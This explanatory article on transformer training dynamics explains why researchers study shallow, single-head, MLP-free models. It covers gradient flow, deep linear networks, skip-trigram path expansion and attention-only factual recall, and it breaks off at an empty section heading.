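# Why researchers study shallow, single-head, MLP-free transformers to understand how transformers learn

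## What is a transformer made of, and what do researchers take out of it?

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and today's large language models build on the same design. Like other neural networks, it is in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start random, and training changes them in many small steps until the formula gives useful output.

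Training dynamics are the changes in a network's weights and behaviour during training. Much of the theory about the training dynamics of transformers concerns stripped-down versions, with some standard parts removed or held fixed so that researchers can analyse how the model learns. A typical one is shallow (one or two layers), with a single attention head and no MLP. Following a token through the standard model shows what those parts are.

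### From token to prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the text is "cats like to", each word is one token, and the model has to predict the fourth. The model first looks up each token's vector in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The number d is the model's width, which is 512 in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues. The model then adds to each of these a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Phuong and Hutter (2022) explain in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* that without these position vectors, the model would treat the text as an unordered bag of words.

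Each position now has a running vector, and the rest of the model is a stack of blocks, also called layers, that add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each part of a block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier parts.

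The first part of a block is attention, the only place where information moves between positions. An attention head decides how much each earlier token matters to the current one and copies information from it. It has three weight matrices, Q, K and V, and multiplies each token's vector x by them to get a query q = Qx, a key k = Kx and a value v = Vx. The query of the current token and the key of token i give a match score:

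sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √m

Here m is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √m because the dot product of two long vectors tends to be large, which they suspected would push the next step into a region where learning nearly stops. That next step is the softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The head then averages the values using these attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix O, and adds the result O(Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ) to the residual stream. In a language model, the sums include only the current token and those before it, because a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

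Suppose the current token is "to", and its match scores with "cats", "like" and itself are 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 (which add up to slightly more than one because of rounding). If the value of "cats" is the vector (1, 0) and the other two tokens both have the value (0, 1), the weighted average is about (0.79, 0.21), so the head has copied mostly from "cats". Raising the first score from 2 to 4 would change the weights to about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the head would copy almost entirely from "cats", but no finite score makes the other two weights exactly zero.

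A standard block runs several heads in parallel. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight, each with its own matrices and with vectors of length 64, an eighth of the model's width. They describe stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that giving each head its own output matrix and summing the results is equivalent. Heads in one layer therefore work independently and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to speak of a model with just one head.

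After attention comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), or feed-forward network. It processes each position separately:

MLP(x) = B · max(0, Ax + a) + b

The matrix A expands the vector from d numbers to a larger number, usually 4d. The max replaces every negative number with zero, and B reduces the vector back to d numbers. The vectors a and b are biases, constants that training also adjusts. Some models use a smoother function than the max, but the function must be nonlinear, because otherwise A and B could be combined into a single matrix.

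Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and offset. The original transformer normalises after each part of the block, whereas OpenAI's GPT-2 normalises before it. After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at "to" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the fourth token.

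### How training changes the weights

The usual training objective is the next-token loss, also called cross-entropy. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the training text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step the other way. With θ for the whole collection of weights and η for the step size, the rule is

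θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Real training runs estimate the gradient from a small batch of text at a time, and most use a refinement of gradient descent such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately.

Theorists often go in the opposite direction and make the rule simpler. In gradient flow the steps become infinitely small, so training turns into a differential equation:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

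A network with a single weight w and loss w²/2 shows how gradient descent relates to gradient flow. The gradient is w, so each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by (1 − η). If w starts at 1, ten steps of size 0.1 bring it to 0.349, and a hundred steps of size 0.01 bring it to 0.366. Gradient flow over the same total time brings it to e⁻¹, or about 0.368. Gradient flow has an exact solution here, w = e⁻ᵗ, and gradient descent with small steps stays close to it. The gradient flow equation is the same for a transformer, but the parameter vector θ has millions or billions of entries and the gradient is far more complicated.

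### Where the weights are

*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) counts the weights in each part of a standard block. In a block of width d, the query, key and value matrices each have d² weights across all heads, and the output matrix has another d², so attention has 4d² in total. The number of heads does not change this total, because adding heads makes each one proportionally narrower. The MLP has one matrix from d to 4d and another from 4d back to d, which together have 8d² weights. For d = 768, a common width for small language models, attention has about 2.4 million weights and the MLP about 4.7 million.

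Removing the MLP thus removes two thirds of the block's weights. The share can be higher in newer designs that put a third matrix in the MLP. *PocketLLM* (2025) counts 12d² for the MLP in Meta's Llama models, which would make it three quarters. Biases and normalisation add very little. *Linear algebra with transformers* (2021) counts 12d² + 13d with them included, and the 13d is about 10,000 weights out of 7.1 million at d = 768. None of these counts includes the embedding and unembedding matrices, whose size depends on the vocabulary.

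### What researchers take out

The table lists the usual simplifications. Few studies make all of them at once.

| Simplification | Standard transformer | Stripped-down version |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer layers | Dozens of blocks in sequence (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3) | One or two |
| One head | Several heads per layer, with their outputs added | A single head |
| No MLP | An MLP after every attention layer | Attention layers alone ("attention-only") |
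| No normalisation or biases | Rescaling around each part, plus learned constants | Neither |
| Merged key–query matrix | Separate matrices K and Q | One trainable matrix in place of the product KᵀQ |
| Linear attention | Softmax turns match scores into weights | The raw match scores serve as the weights |
| Frozen weights | Training changes every weight | Some weights keep random or hand-picked values |
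| Synthetic data | Text from books, websites and so on | Sequences drawn from a rule the researchers chose |
| Plain gradient descent | Adam or a similar method | Gradient descent or gradient flow |

Leaving aside the division by √m, the match score between token i and the current token is (Kxᵢ) · (Qx) = xᵢᵀKᵀQx. The key and query matrices appear only as the product KᵀQ, so they can be merged into one matrix. Elhage and colleagues do this to describe models trained with separate key and query matrices, where merging changes the notation but not the model. Theorists who study training usually go further and let gradient descent adjust the product directly, as one matrix. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, cite twenty theoretical papers that do so.

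Linear attention drops the softmax and, in most versions, divides the scores by the context length instead. With the scores 2, 0 and 0 from before, the weights become 0.67, 0 and 0. The weights no longer have to add up to one, and a negative score would subtract a token's value from the total. Zhang and colleagues note that the name is a little misleading, because the output is still a nonlinear function of the input. The token vectors enter three times, through the query, the keys and the values, so doubling every vector multiplies the head's output by eight.

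Researchers freeze some weights for all or part of training. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studies a two-layer model whose embeddings and value matrices stay at their random starting values. It also fixes the query matrix to the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, so training the key matrix takes the place of training both. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) freezes only the value matrix, and describes this as a common way to isolate how softmax attention learns. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) freezes weights for only part of training. The output layer takes one step of gradient descent, then the attention weights take one, and then the output layer trains alone until it settles.

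How much researchers remove from a transformer depends on what they want to explain. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, want to explain how a model stores facts, so they keep the MLP. They count seven weight matrices and two normalisations in a standard one-layer transformer, and train two matrices: a merged key–query matrix and the first matrix of the MLP. Near the other extreme, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studies a model's ability to get better at a task from examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. It uses one layer, one head, linear attention, a merged key–query matrix and a value matrix fixed to the identity, which leaves a single matrix to train.

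### The simplest common model

Many of these papers start from a one-layer, single-head, attention-only transformer with softmax attention. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, write it in a form that fits on one line:

p = softmax( W₁ X · softmax( Xᵀ W₂ x ) )

X is a matrix whose columns are the embeddings of the tokens in the context, and x is its last column, the current token. The formula is computed from the inside out. W₂ is the merged key–query matrix, and XᵀW₂x is the list of match scores. The inner softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which for "cats like to" might be 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Multiplying by X gives the weighted average of the three embeddings. W₁ combines the value, output and unembedding matrices, and multiplying by it gives one score per vocabulary token. The outer softmax turns those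 scores into the probabilities p.

Besides the MLP, the model lacks position vectors, normalisation and biases. The average goes straight to the output instead of being added to a residual stream. Wu and colleagues also leave the embeddings untrained and assume they are vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, so no two tokens resemble one another at the start.

What remains is small enough to write out its gradient flow in full. Call the attention weights a, and let y be the vector with a 1 for the correct next token and 0 everywhere else. For a single training example with the next-token loss, the chain rule gives

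dW₁/dt = (y − p)(Xa)ᵀ

dW₂/dt = X (diag(a) − aaᵀ) Xᵀ W₁ᵀ (y − p) xᵀ

where diag(a) is the matrix with the attention weights on its diagonal. Both equations contain the prediction error y − p, so learning slows as the predictions improve. The first strengthens the link between the tokens that currently get attention and the correct answer. The second raises the score of a token if attending to it would have helped more than the present average does, and lowers it if it would have helped less. Each equation also depends on the other matrix: W₁ stands in the second, and W₂ determines the attention weights a in the first. Wu and colleagues separate the two by training W₁ first, on contexts of one token, where the attention weight is always 1, and then holding it fixed while W₂ trains.

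Other papers restore some of the missing parts. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) keep the key and query matrices separate and also train the embeddings, so four matrices change together under gradient flow. Their data is synthetic and simple. At each step, the sequence either repeats the current token, with a fixed probability, or draws a new one from a fixed distribution in which one token is more common than the others. The researchers therefore know the best possible prediction exactly and can compare the model's output with it throughout training.

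## Why not analyse the full model from the start?

Researchers know a full transformer's architecture, its training data and the rule that updates its weights, and they can save every weight and gradient at every training step. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. A modern model has hundreds of billions of weights that affect one another, and the paper says that a theory tracking each of them seems "all but hopeless".

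Researchers work on stripped-down transformers because they can solve the equations, test what a part does by removing it, and find patterns to look for in larger models. A simplification may help with only one of these. For example, merging the key and query matrices makes the equations easier to solve but does not test any part of the model.

### Getting equations that someone can solve

Even one layer is difficult to analyse, because theorists can study hardly any of its seven weight matrices in isolation. The MLP takes the output of attention as its input, so changing the attention weights changes that input. The gradient for the attention weights also passes through the MLP, so which tokens are useful to attend to depends on the MLP's current weights. Xu and Chen call these gradients "entangled".

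*Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) names two more obstacles, the softmax and the nonconvex loss. The softmax ties all the tokens together, because raising one attention weight lowers the others, and standard proofs about simpler networks do not directly apply. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point. With a nonconvex loss, training can stall on a flat stretch or settle in a valley that is not the lowest.

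Theorists can make different simplifications. The same paper keeps the softmax and several heads, but covers only training in which the weights stay close to their random starting values. Chen and colleagues let the weights move much further, but in a model with one head and no MLP. Their four equations are still too complicated to solve all at once, so they work near critical points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero. Close to such a point, linear equations, which can be solved exactly, approximate the real ones well. They describe training by joining several of these local solutions.

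### Taking a part out to see what it does

An experiment by Xu and Chen shows how removal can serve as a test. They made up 1,000 pairs of a subject and an answer, and wrote sentences joining each pair with one of five interchangeable phrases, such as "was born in" between a name and a city. The subject, phrase and answer are one token each. The model has to predict the phrase from the subject, then the answer from both. The subject gives no information about which of the five phrases follows, so the lowest possible loss, averaged over the two predictions, is half of ln 5, or 0.8047.

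A standard one-layer transformer reached a loss of 0.8064. When the researchers replaced its attention with a plain average, in which every token gets the same weight, the loss was almost the same, at 0.8068. Without the MLP, it was 5.5875. On this task, the model needed the MLP but not trained attention. When the researchers added irrelevant context to the sentences, the plain average with an MLP failed, while a simplified model with trained attention succeeded, presumably because it could ignore the extra tokens.

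One problem with such tests is that removing the MLP also removes most of the weights. Xu and Chen credit the MLP's success to its large number of weights. A model that knew the five phrases and guessed evenly among 1,000 answers would have a loss of about 4.26, and the attention-only model had a higher loss than that. This suggests that it was too small for the task or trained badly, and a wider one might have done better. A fairer comparison would give both models the same number of weights.

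Researchers can also isolate one part of a model by simplifying the parts around it. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) studies tasks with nonlinear relations between inputs and outputs, which both softmax attention and an MLP could help capture. It uses linear attention, partly to make the MLP's role easier to see.

### Finding patterns to look for in large models

Unlike most of the theorists, Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer language models, which means working out from the trained weights what computation a model performs. They found it most fruitful to start with the simplest possible models and work up, so they trained and studied attention-only transformers with at most two layers.

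Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and the current token is "Ada", the head raises the probability of "Lovelace". The one-layer models had no such heads. The researchers also report that large models with MLPs form many induction heads, built in the same basic way. This mechanism would have been much harder to notice first in a model with 96 layers.

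Elhage and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the MLPs. First, earlier reverse-engineering work had dealt with an image-recognition network that had no attention heads, so the heads were the new problem, and studying them alone allowed a cleaner treatment. Second, they had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", which they call "a major weakness of our work". A third of a large model's weights lie outside the MLPs, but they expect their approach to explain even less than that, because many attention heads interact with the MLPs.

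*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* leaves out MLP layers and makes other simplifications that it describes as more superficial. For example, it omits biases, but a model without biases can imitate one that has them if one entry of its vectors always equals one.

### The precedent of deep linear networks

Theorists simplified neural networks in this way before transformers existed. A deep linear network is a stack of weight matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. With two layers, it is

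y = W₂W₁x

The two matrices multiply into one, so this network can compute only what a single matrix can. But it trains differently, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other matrix, as in a transformer.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations exactly for certain starting weights. They assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, so the data affect training only through the correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength s. In data about animals, one pattern might link being a bird to having feathers and laying eggs.

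With the right starting weights, the patterns do not interact, and two numbers describe the progress of each. The number a is how strongly the first layer carries the pattern, and b is how strongly the second layer does. Under gradient flow they follow

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ sets the unit of time. Learning stops when ab = s. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

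τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

which has the solution

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

where u₀ is the starting value. The curve is S-shaped: u stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off at s.

If one pattern has strength 4 and another has strength 1, and both start at u₀ = 0.001, the stronger pattern reaches half its final value after about 1.04τ. By then the weaker one has reached only 0.8% of its final value, and it takes about 3.45τ to get halfway. The network thus learns the strongest patterns in the data first. A single matrix trained on the same data would get halfway on both patterns after 0.69τ. Since the data is the same, the order of learning must come from having two layers.

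The exact solution needs special starting weights, but Saxe and colleagues found that it also predicts training from small random weights reasonably well. Their test data had 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree, somewhat like an evolutionary tree. A nonlinear network trained on the same data followed similar curves. Saxe and colleagues warn that this agreement is "likely to be problem dependent".

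Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First*. They argue that new studies should first try to explain a phenomenon by the network's layered structure alone, and prioritise this over studying nonlinearity until the limits of layerwise linear models are clear. One example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. Researchers first saw grokking on arithmetic problems, and some thought it depended on that kind of data. In a linear model, the delay comes from starting weights that are too large relative to the outputs the network has to produce. Nam and colleagues cite an experiment in which scaling down the output removed the delay, including in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. They accept that some phenomena may need nonlinearity to explain.

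*Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2023) reports that shallow transformers with linear attention, trained on regression tasks, reproduce several prominent features of ordinary transformer training. This supports using linear models to study optimisation, but the same feature could have different causes in the two models.

### The comparison with physics

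Simon and colleagues compare solvable models of learning to two standard examples from physics, the harmonic oscillator (such as a weight on an ideal spring) and the hydrogen atom, which has a single electron. Physicists can solve both exactly, and use them to build intuition about systems they cannot solve. Simon and colleagues see deep linear networks as playing the same role in a future "learning mechanics".

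Simon and colleagues also discuss networks that are linear in their weights instead of their inputs, which theorists get by approximating a network near its starting weights. The approximation can predict how well some networks do on new data, but it leaves out feature learning, the change in a network's internal representation of the data as it trains. Other models, including solvable models of attention, are nonlinear in both inputs and weights. Simon and colleagues concede that each of these "captures a slice" of the dynamics and that "no unified framework has emerged".

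This is an important difference from physics. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) distinguishes toy models that belong to a well-confirmed theory from toy models that stand alone. A model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet belongs to Newtonian mechanics, so physicists can use Newton's laws to add the other planets and correct the orbit. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation stands alone. It puts two groups of agents on a grid and lets each agent move if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are from its own group. The groups end up separated, although no agent needs segregation to stay where it is. But there is no established theory for working out how the result would change if the model included income or education.

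Reutlinger and colleagues argue that the planetary model can give a "how-actually" explanation of why the real orbit has its shape. They call the explanation from Schelling's model "how-possibly" because it shows how segregation could arise, without establishing that it arose this way in any particular city.

Stripped-down transformers fall between the two. As with the planets, researchers can write down the exact equations for the full model. But they have no general way to calculate how much a solution changes when they put the MLP back, so they have to run the larger model to find out. A theorem about a small transformer therefore gives only a how-possibly explanation until experiments on larger models support it. Such an explanation can still be useful. Schelling's model shows that segregation doesn't require strong prejudice, and an attention-only model with induction heads shows that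 induction heads don't require MLPs.

Some omissions are easier to justify than others. Reutlinger and colleagues discuss the philosopher Michael Strevens's view that leaving something out of a model amounts to saying it makes no difference to the result. Leaving out biases makes almost no difference because other weights can do their job, but leaving out the MLP did make a difference in Xu and Chen's experiment with facts. Researchers therefore have to justify each omission separately, and a justification that holds for one task may fail for another.

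### What kind of result a study gives

Papers on training dynamics differ in how much of training they describe. Some describe the full dynamics, meaning the path the weights take from start to end. Others calculate only the first gradient steps, or only the end points, which are the weights where training could stop or where the loss is lowest.

Saxe and colleagues' solution shows how much a partial result can miss. For the two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, the first gradient step is tiny. If learning continued at that speed, both patterns would take about 250τ to get halfway, but they actually take 1.04τ and 3.45τ. A single matrix ends up computing the same thing as the two-layer network, so the end point alone doesn't reveal that the two-layer network learned the patterns one after the other. Finding a point where the gradient is zero doesn't prove that training ends there either, since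 the gradient is zero at a = b = 0 but even a tiny push in the right direction starts learning.

The same thing happens in transformers. Tian, Wang and colleagues found in *JoMA* (2023) that when a model combines attention with an MLP, attention first narrows to a few tokens and later widens again. Looking only at the first training step and the end point would miss this. Xu and Chen likewise argue that gradients and critical points are not enough to describe how a transformer trains, or even what it is like at the end of training.

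Partial results are still useful. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* by Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) identifies the best possible solution that training one layer of linear attention could reach, which gives other researchers something to compare trained models with. Bietti and colleagues calculate the first gradient steps, which lets them analyse a two-layer model. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure* by Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) also studies a two-layer model, training the layers one at a time.

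Full solutions usually require a simpler model or a special limit. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024) uses linear attention. *Scan and Snap* (2023), an earlier paper from the *JoMA* group, keeps the softmax but has no MLP. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) follows several heads at once by assuming that the input vectors have an extremely large number of entries. It compares the predicted curves with simulations on vectors with 10,000 entries.

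The table below builds on Xu and Chen's comparison of earlier work. It differs from theirs on *JoMA*, which they list as having uniform attention even though its attention scores are trained. They also list Zhang, Frei and Bartlett under both full dynamics and gradients, while the table below lists only full dynamics.

| Study | Task | Layers | Heads | MLP | Attention | Weights that train | Kind of result |
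|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 2021 | Next token in real text | Up to 2 | Several | No | Softmax | All | End points (trained models examined) |
| Bietti and colleagues, 2023 | Recall from the prompt | 2 | 1 | No | Softmax | Key matrices and an output matrix | First gradient steps |
| *Scan and Snap*, 2023 | Next token in synthetic data | 1 | 1 | No | Softmax | Merged key–query and output matrices | Full dynamics |
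| Tian and colleagues, 2023 | Prediction from tokens that occur together | 1 | 1 | Yes | Linear, exponential or softmax | Attention scores and lower MLP matrix | Full dynamics, under extra assumptions |
| Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023 | Regression from examples in the prompt | 1 | 1 | No | Linear | All | End points |
| Ahn and colleagues, 2023 | Regression from examples in the prompt | A few | 1 | No | Linear | All | Experiments on whole training runs |
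| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2024 | Regression from examples in the prompt | 1 | 1 | No | Linear | Merged key–query and value matrices | Full dynamics |
| Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024 | Finding which earlier token matters | 2 | 1 | No | Softmax | Merged key–query matrices, in turn | Dynamics of one layer at a time |
| Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025 | Regression from examples in the prompt | 1 | Several | No | Linear | All | Full dynamics |
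| Xu and Chen, 2025 | Storing and retrieving facts | 1 | 1 | Yes | Softmax | Merged key–query and first MLP matrices | Full dynamics |
| *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, 2026 | Learning from examples in the prompt | 1 | 1 | No | Linear | Merged key–query matrix | Full dynamics |
| *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, 2026 | Finding the one informative token | 1 | Several | No | Softmax and variants | Attention weights | Full dynamics, for very long vectors |
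| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Next token in synthetic data | 1 | 1 | No | Softmax | All | Full dynamics, stage by stage |

All the studies in the table that derive full dynamics use single-layer models, so none of them covers the two-layer models in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads.

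## What is lost when the MLP is removed?

Removing the MLP from a one-layer transformer takes away two thirds of the block's weights and the only nonlinear step between the attention layer and the output scores. It also makes the model much easier to understand, because the whole model becomes a sum of terms that researchers can study one at a time. How much the loss matters depends on the task and on how many heads and layers remain.

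### The gain: a sum of paths

Let tᵢ be a vector with a 1 in the place of token i in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else, and let t be the same for the current token. With E for the embedding matrix and U for the unembedding matrix, token i enters the model as Etᵢ. Ignoring position vectors and normalisation, a one-layer model without an MLP gives the possible next tokens the scores

scores = U ( Et + Σₕ Oₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ VₕEtᵢ )

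where h runs over the heads and aₕᵢ is the attention weight that head h gives to token i. Apart from the attention weights, everything here is matrix multiplication, so the brackets multiply out:

scores = (UE) t + Σₕ Σᵢ aₕᵢ (UOₕVₕE) tᵢ

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term corresponds to one route from an input token to the output. The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer. It depends only on the current token, so it can learn at most bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

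Each of the other terms belongs to a head, and two large tables describe what that head does. The matrix UOₕVₕE is the output–value circuit. It lists how much attending to a given token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The query–key circuit lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one. It comes from writing the match score in terms of tokens:

sᵢ = tᵢᵀ (EᵀKₕᵀQₕE) t

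Together, the two tables link an earlier token, the current token and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens can come between the first two. In "keep … in mind", the current token "in" attends back to "keep", and this raises the score of "mind" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer attention-only transformer as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models.

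An MLP would prevent this expansion because applying max(0, x) to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each part and then adding. With the inputs 1 and −1, max(0, 1 − 1) is 0, but max(0, 1) + max(0, −1) is 1. The effect of one head would then depend on what the other heads and the direct path had added.

Elhage and colleagues read these tables and found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised the score of that token or similar ones. Some heads did this for words that the tokeniser splits. "Ralph" is a single token after a space but becomes "R" and "alph" without one, so a head at "R" attends back to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the score of "alph". Other entries look more like knowledge. When "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is "K", one head raises the score of "nes", the next piece of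 "Knesset".

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database. We can know how it works, but nobody can keep all of its contents in mind.

### Where skip-trigrams mislead

A single head cannot score each skip-trigram independently. Its effect on a next token is the attention weight, which depends on the earlier and current tokens, times an entry of the output–value circuit, which depends on the earlier and next tokens. Neither factor depends on both the current and next tokens.

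Elhage and colleagues give the example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". For one head to help predict both phrases, "in" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head then also raises the scores of the wrong combinations, "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". If the attention weight is 0.5 in both cases and "keep" adds 4 to both scores, all four combinations gain 2. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind. The bigram table can partly reduce them by making "in bay" unlikely whatever came before, but "keep" still makes it more likely than it should be.

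Two heads could separate "keep in mind" from "keep at bay", with one attending to "keep" only from "in" and the other only from "at". With an MLP, one head would be enough. Suppose k is 1 when the head has copied "keep" and 0 otherwise, and n is 1 when the current token is "in" and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes max(0, k + n − 1) is active only when both are 1, so it can raise the probability of "mind" after "in" without also raising it after "at".

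The skip-trigram description has another limit. The softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores, so a one-layer model is not mathematically equivalent to a list of skip-trigrams whose effects add up. Readers have disagreed about this, with some taking the description to mean that the two are equivalent. Suppose the current token is "in", with match scores of 4 for "keep", 8 for "born" and 0 for "in" itself, and only "keep" affects the score of "mind", adding 5 times its attention weight. In a text with "keep" but not "born", "keep" gets a weight of 0.98 and adds 4.91. If "born" also appears, the weight of "keep" drops to 0.02 and it adds only 0.09. A list of independent effects would still predict 4.91, because "born" has no effect on "mind" by itself.

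The reply is that skip-trigrams were never meant to be independent in this sense. Each has a strength in the query–key circuit, and a stronger one can take attention away from a weaker one. Elhage and colleagues note that the attention weight depends on all the earlier tokens, but once that weight is known, the effect of attending to a token depends only on that token. They suggest running the model once to record the attention weights and then holding them fixed, which makes the scores an exactly linear function of the tokens. The tables accurately describe the model's weights, but predicting what the model does with a particular text also requires working out how the skip-trigrams compete.

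### Storing facts without an MLP

Recalling a fact also means combining a subject with a relation. The answer "Paris" depends on both "France" and "capital". Attention can only add up what it copies from the two tokens, but Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that this sum can be enough to recall the fact.

In their attention-only construction, each token raises the score of every answer connected with it. "France" raises the scores of its capital, its president and so on, and "capital" raises the scores of all capitals. Only "Paris" is raised by both, so it scores highest. Other candidates also gain, as "bay" does in the example above, but their scores stay lower.

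The votes have to be stored in the weights, and this is where size matters. The simplest way to store n input–output pairs in a single matrix is to add up one term for each pair:

W = Σ uₓeₓᵀ

where eₓ is the input embedding and uₓ is the embedding of the matching output. This is a linear associative memory. If the embeddings are random vectors of length one, multiplying W by eₓ gives roughly uₓ plus interference from the other pairs. The correct output gets a score of about 1. For a wrong output, each of the other pairs typically contributes about 1/d, with a random sign, so n of them add up to about √n/d. The interference is therefore small when n is well below d². Embeddings at exact right angles would cause no interference, but only d of them fit in d dimensions, so this way of storing pairs would hold at most d.

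Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, use this to compare one-layer models with and without an MLP. Each sequence in their task consists of random tokens, one of which carries a marker. The model has to find the marked token and output its partner, and every token in the vocabulary has a different partner. With a vocabulary of n tokens, the attention-only model has to store n pairs in one d-by-d matrix, which requires

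d² ≳ n

The symbol ≳ leaves out constants and powers of log n. Without these factors, the width is about 224 for n = 50,000, a typical vocabulary size for a language model.

The omitted logarithms make a large difference. In experiments on linear memories, Nichani, Lee and Bietti found that d² had to grow like n log n, which for 50,000 tokens would mean a width of about 736 if the constant were one. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that the simple sum of terms provably works when d² is much larger than n(log n)⁴. For the same number of tokens, that would mean a width far above 26,000. The figure of 224 is thus a guide to how the required width grows, and a real model might need several times more.

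With an MLP of m neurons, the main condition becomes

md ≳ n

so a wide MLP can make up for a narrow embedding. How narrow depends on the neurons' nonlinear function. For the one in Vural and colleagues' experiments, the width needs to be at least of the order of the cube root of n, or about 37 for 50,000 tokens. The MLP would then need roughly 1,360 neurons. For some other functions, the theorem allows no reduction at all, but Vural and colleagues suspect that this is an artefact of their proof, which covers only three gradient steps.

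In this comparison, storage takes about the same number of weights with or without an MLP, since 224 × 224 and 1,360 × 37 both come to about 50,000. But the MLP changes where the weights can go. An attention-only model with one head can store more only by widening its embeddings, whereas an MLP can grow while the rest of the model stays the same.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti found the same exchange between MLP and attention weights in models with several heads. They trained one-layer transformers of many shapes on invented facts and measured how many facts each could learn with at least 99% accuracy. That number grew in proportion to the total number of weights. On a set of 32 subjects and 32 relations, attention weights could replace MLP weights with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as attention had enough weights to pick out the subject and relation from irrelevant tokens.

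The attention-only model in Xu and Chen's experiment was therefore probably too small for its 1,000 facts, rather than unable to store facts in attention at all.

A model with enough weights to store the facts may still fail to learn them in training. Vural and colleagues show that longer sequences make the marked token harder to find. When sequence length grew in proportion to the vocabulary, with n log n training examples, the number of weights in the attention-only model had to grow about as fast as n², instead of n. Using n^1.5 examples lowered the exponent from 2.02 to 1.42. With 16 passes over the data using Adam, the number of weights needed grew nearly in proportion to n, which is optimal.

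An attention-only model may also learn which answers fit a relation before it learns which one belongs to each subject. Nichani, Lee and Bietti analysed a linear-attention model trained on data with many more subjects than relations. Each relation appears in far more examples than each subject, so the model learns what the relation implies first. At this stage, it would answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country. In an experiment with eight possible answers per relation, the loss plateaued at ln 8 (about 2.08), the loss from guessing at random among the eight, before falling to zero. The same stage appeared with softmax attention and random embeddings.

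### How attention and MLPs divide the work

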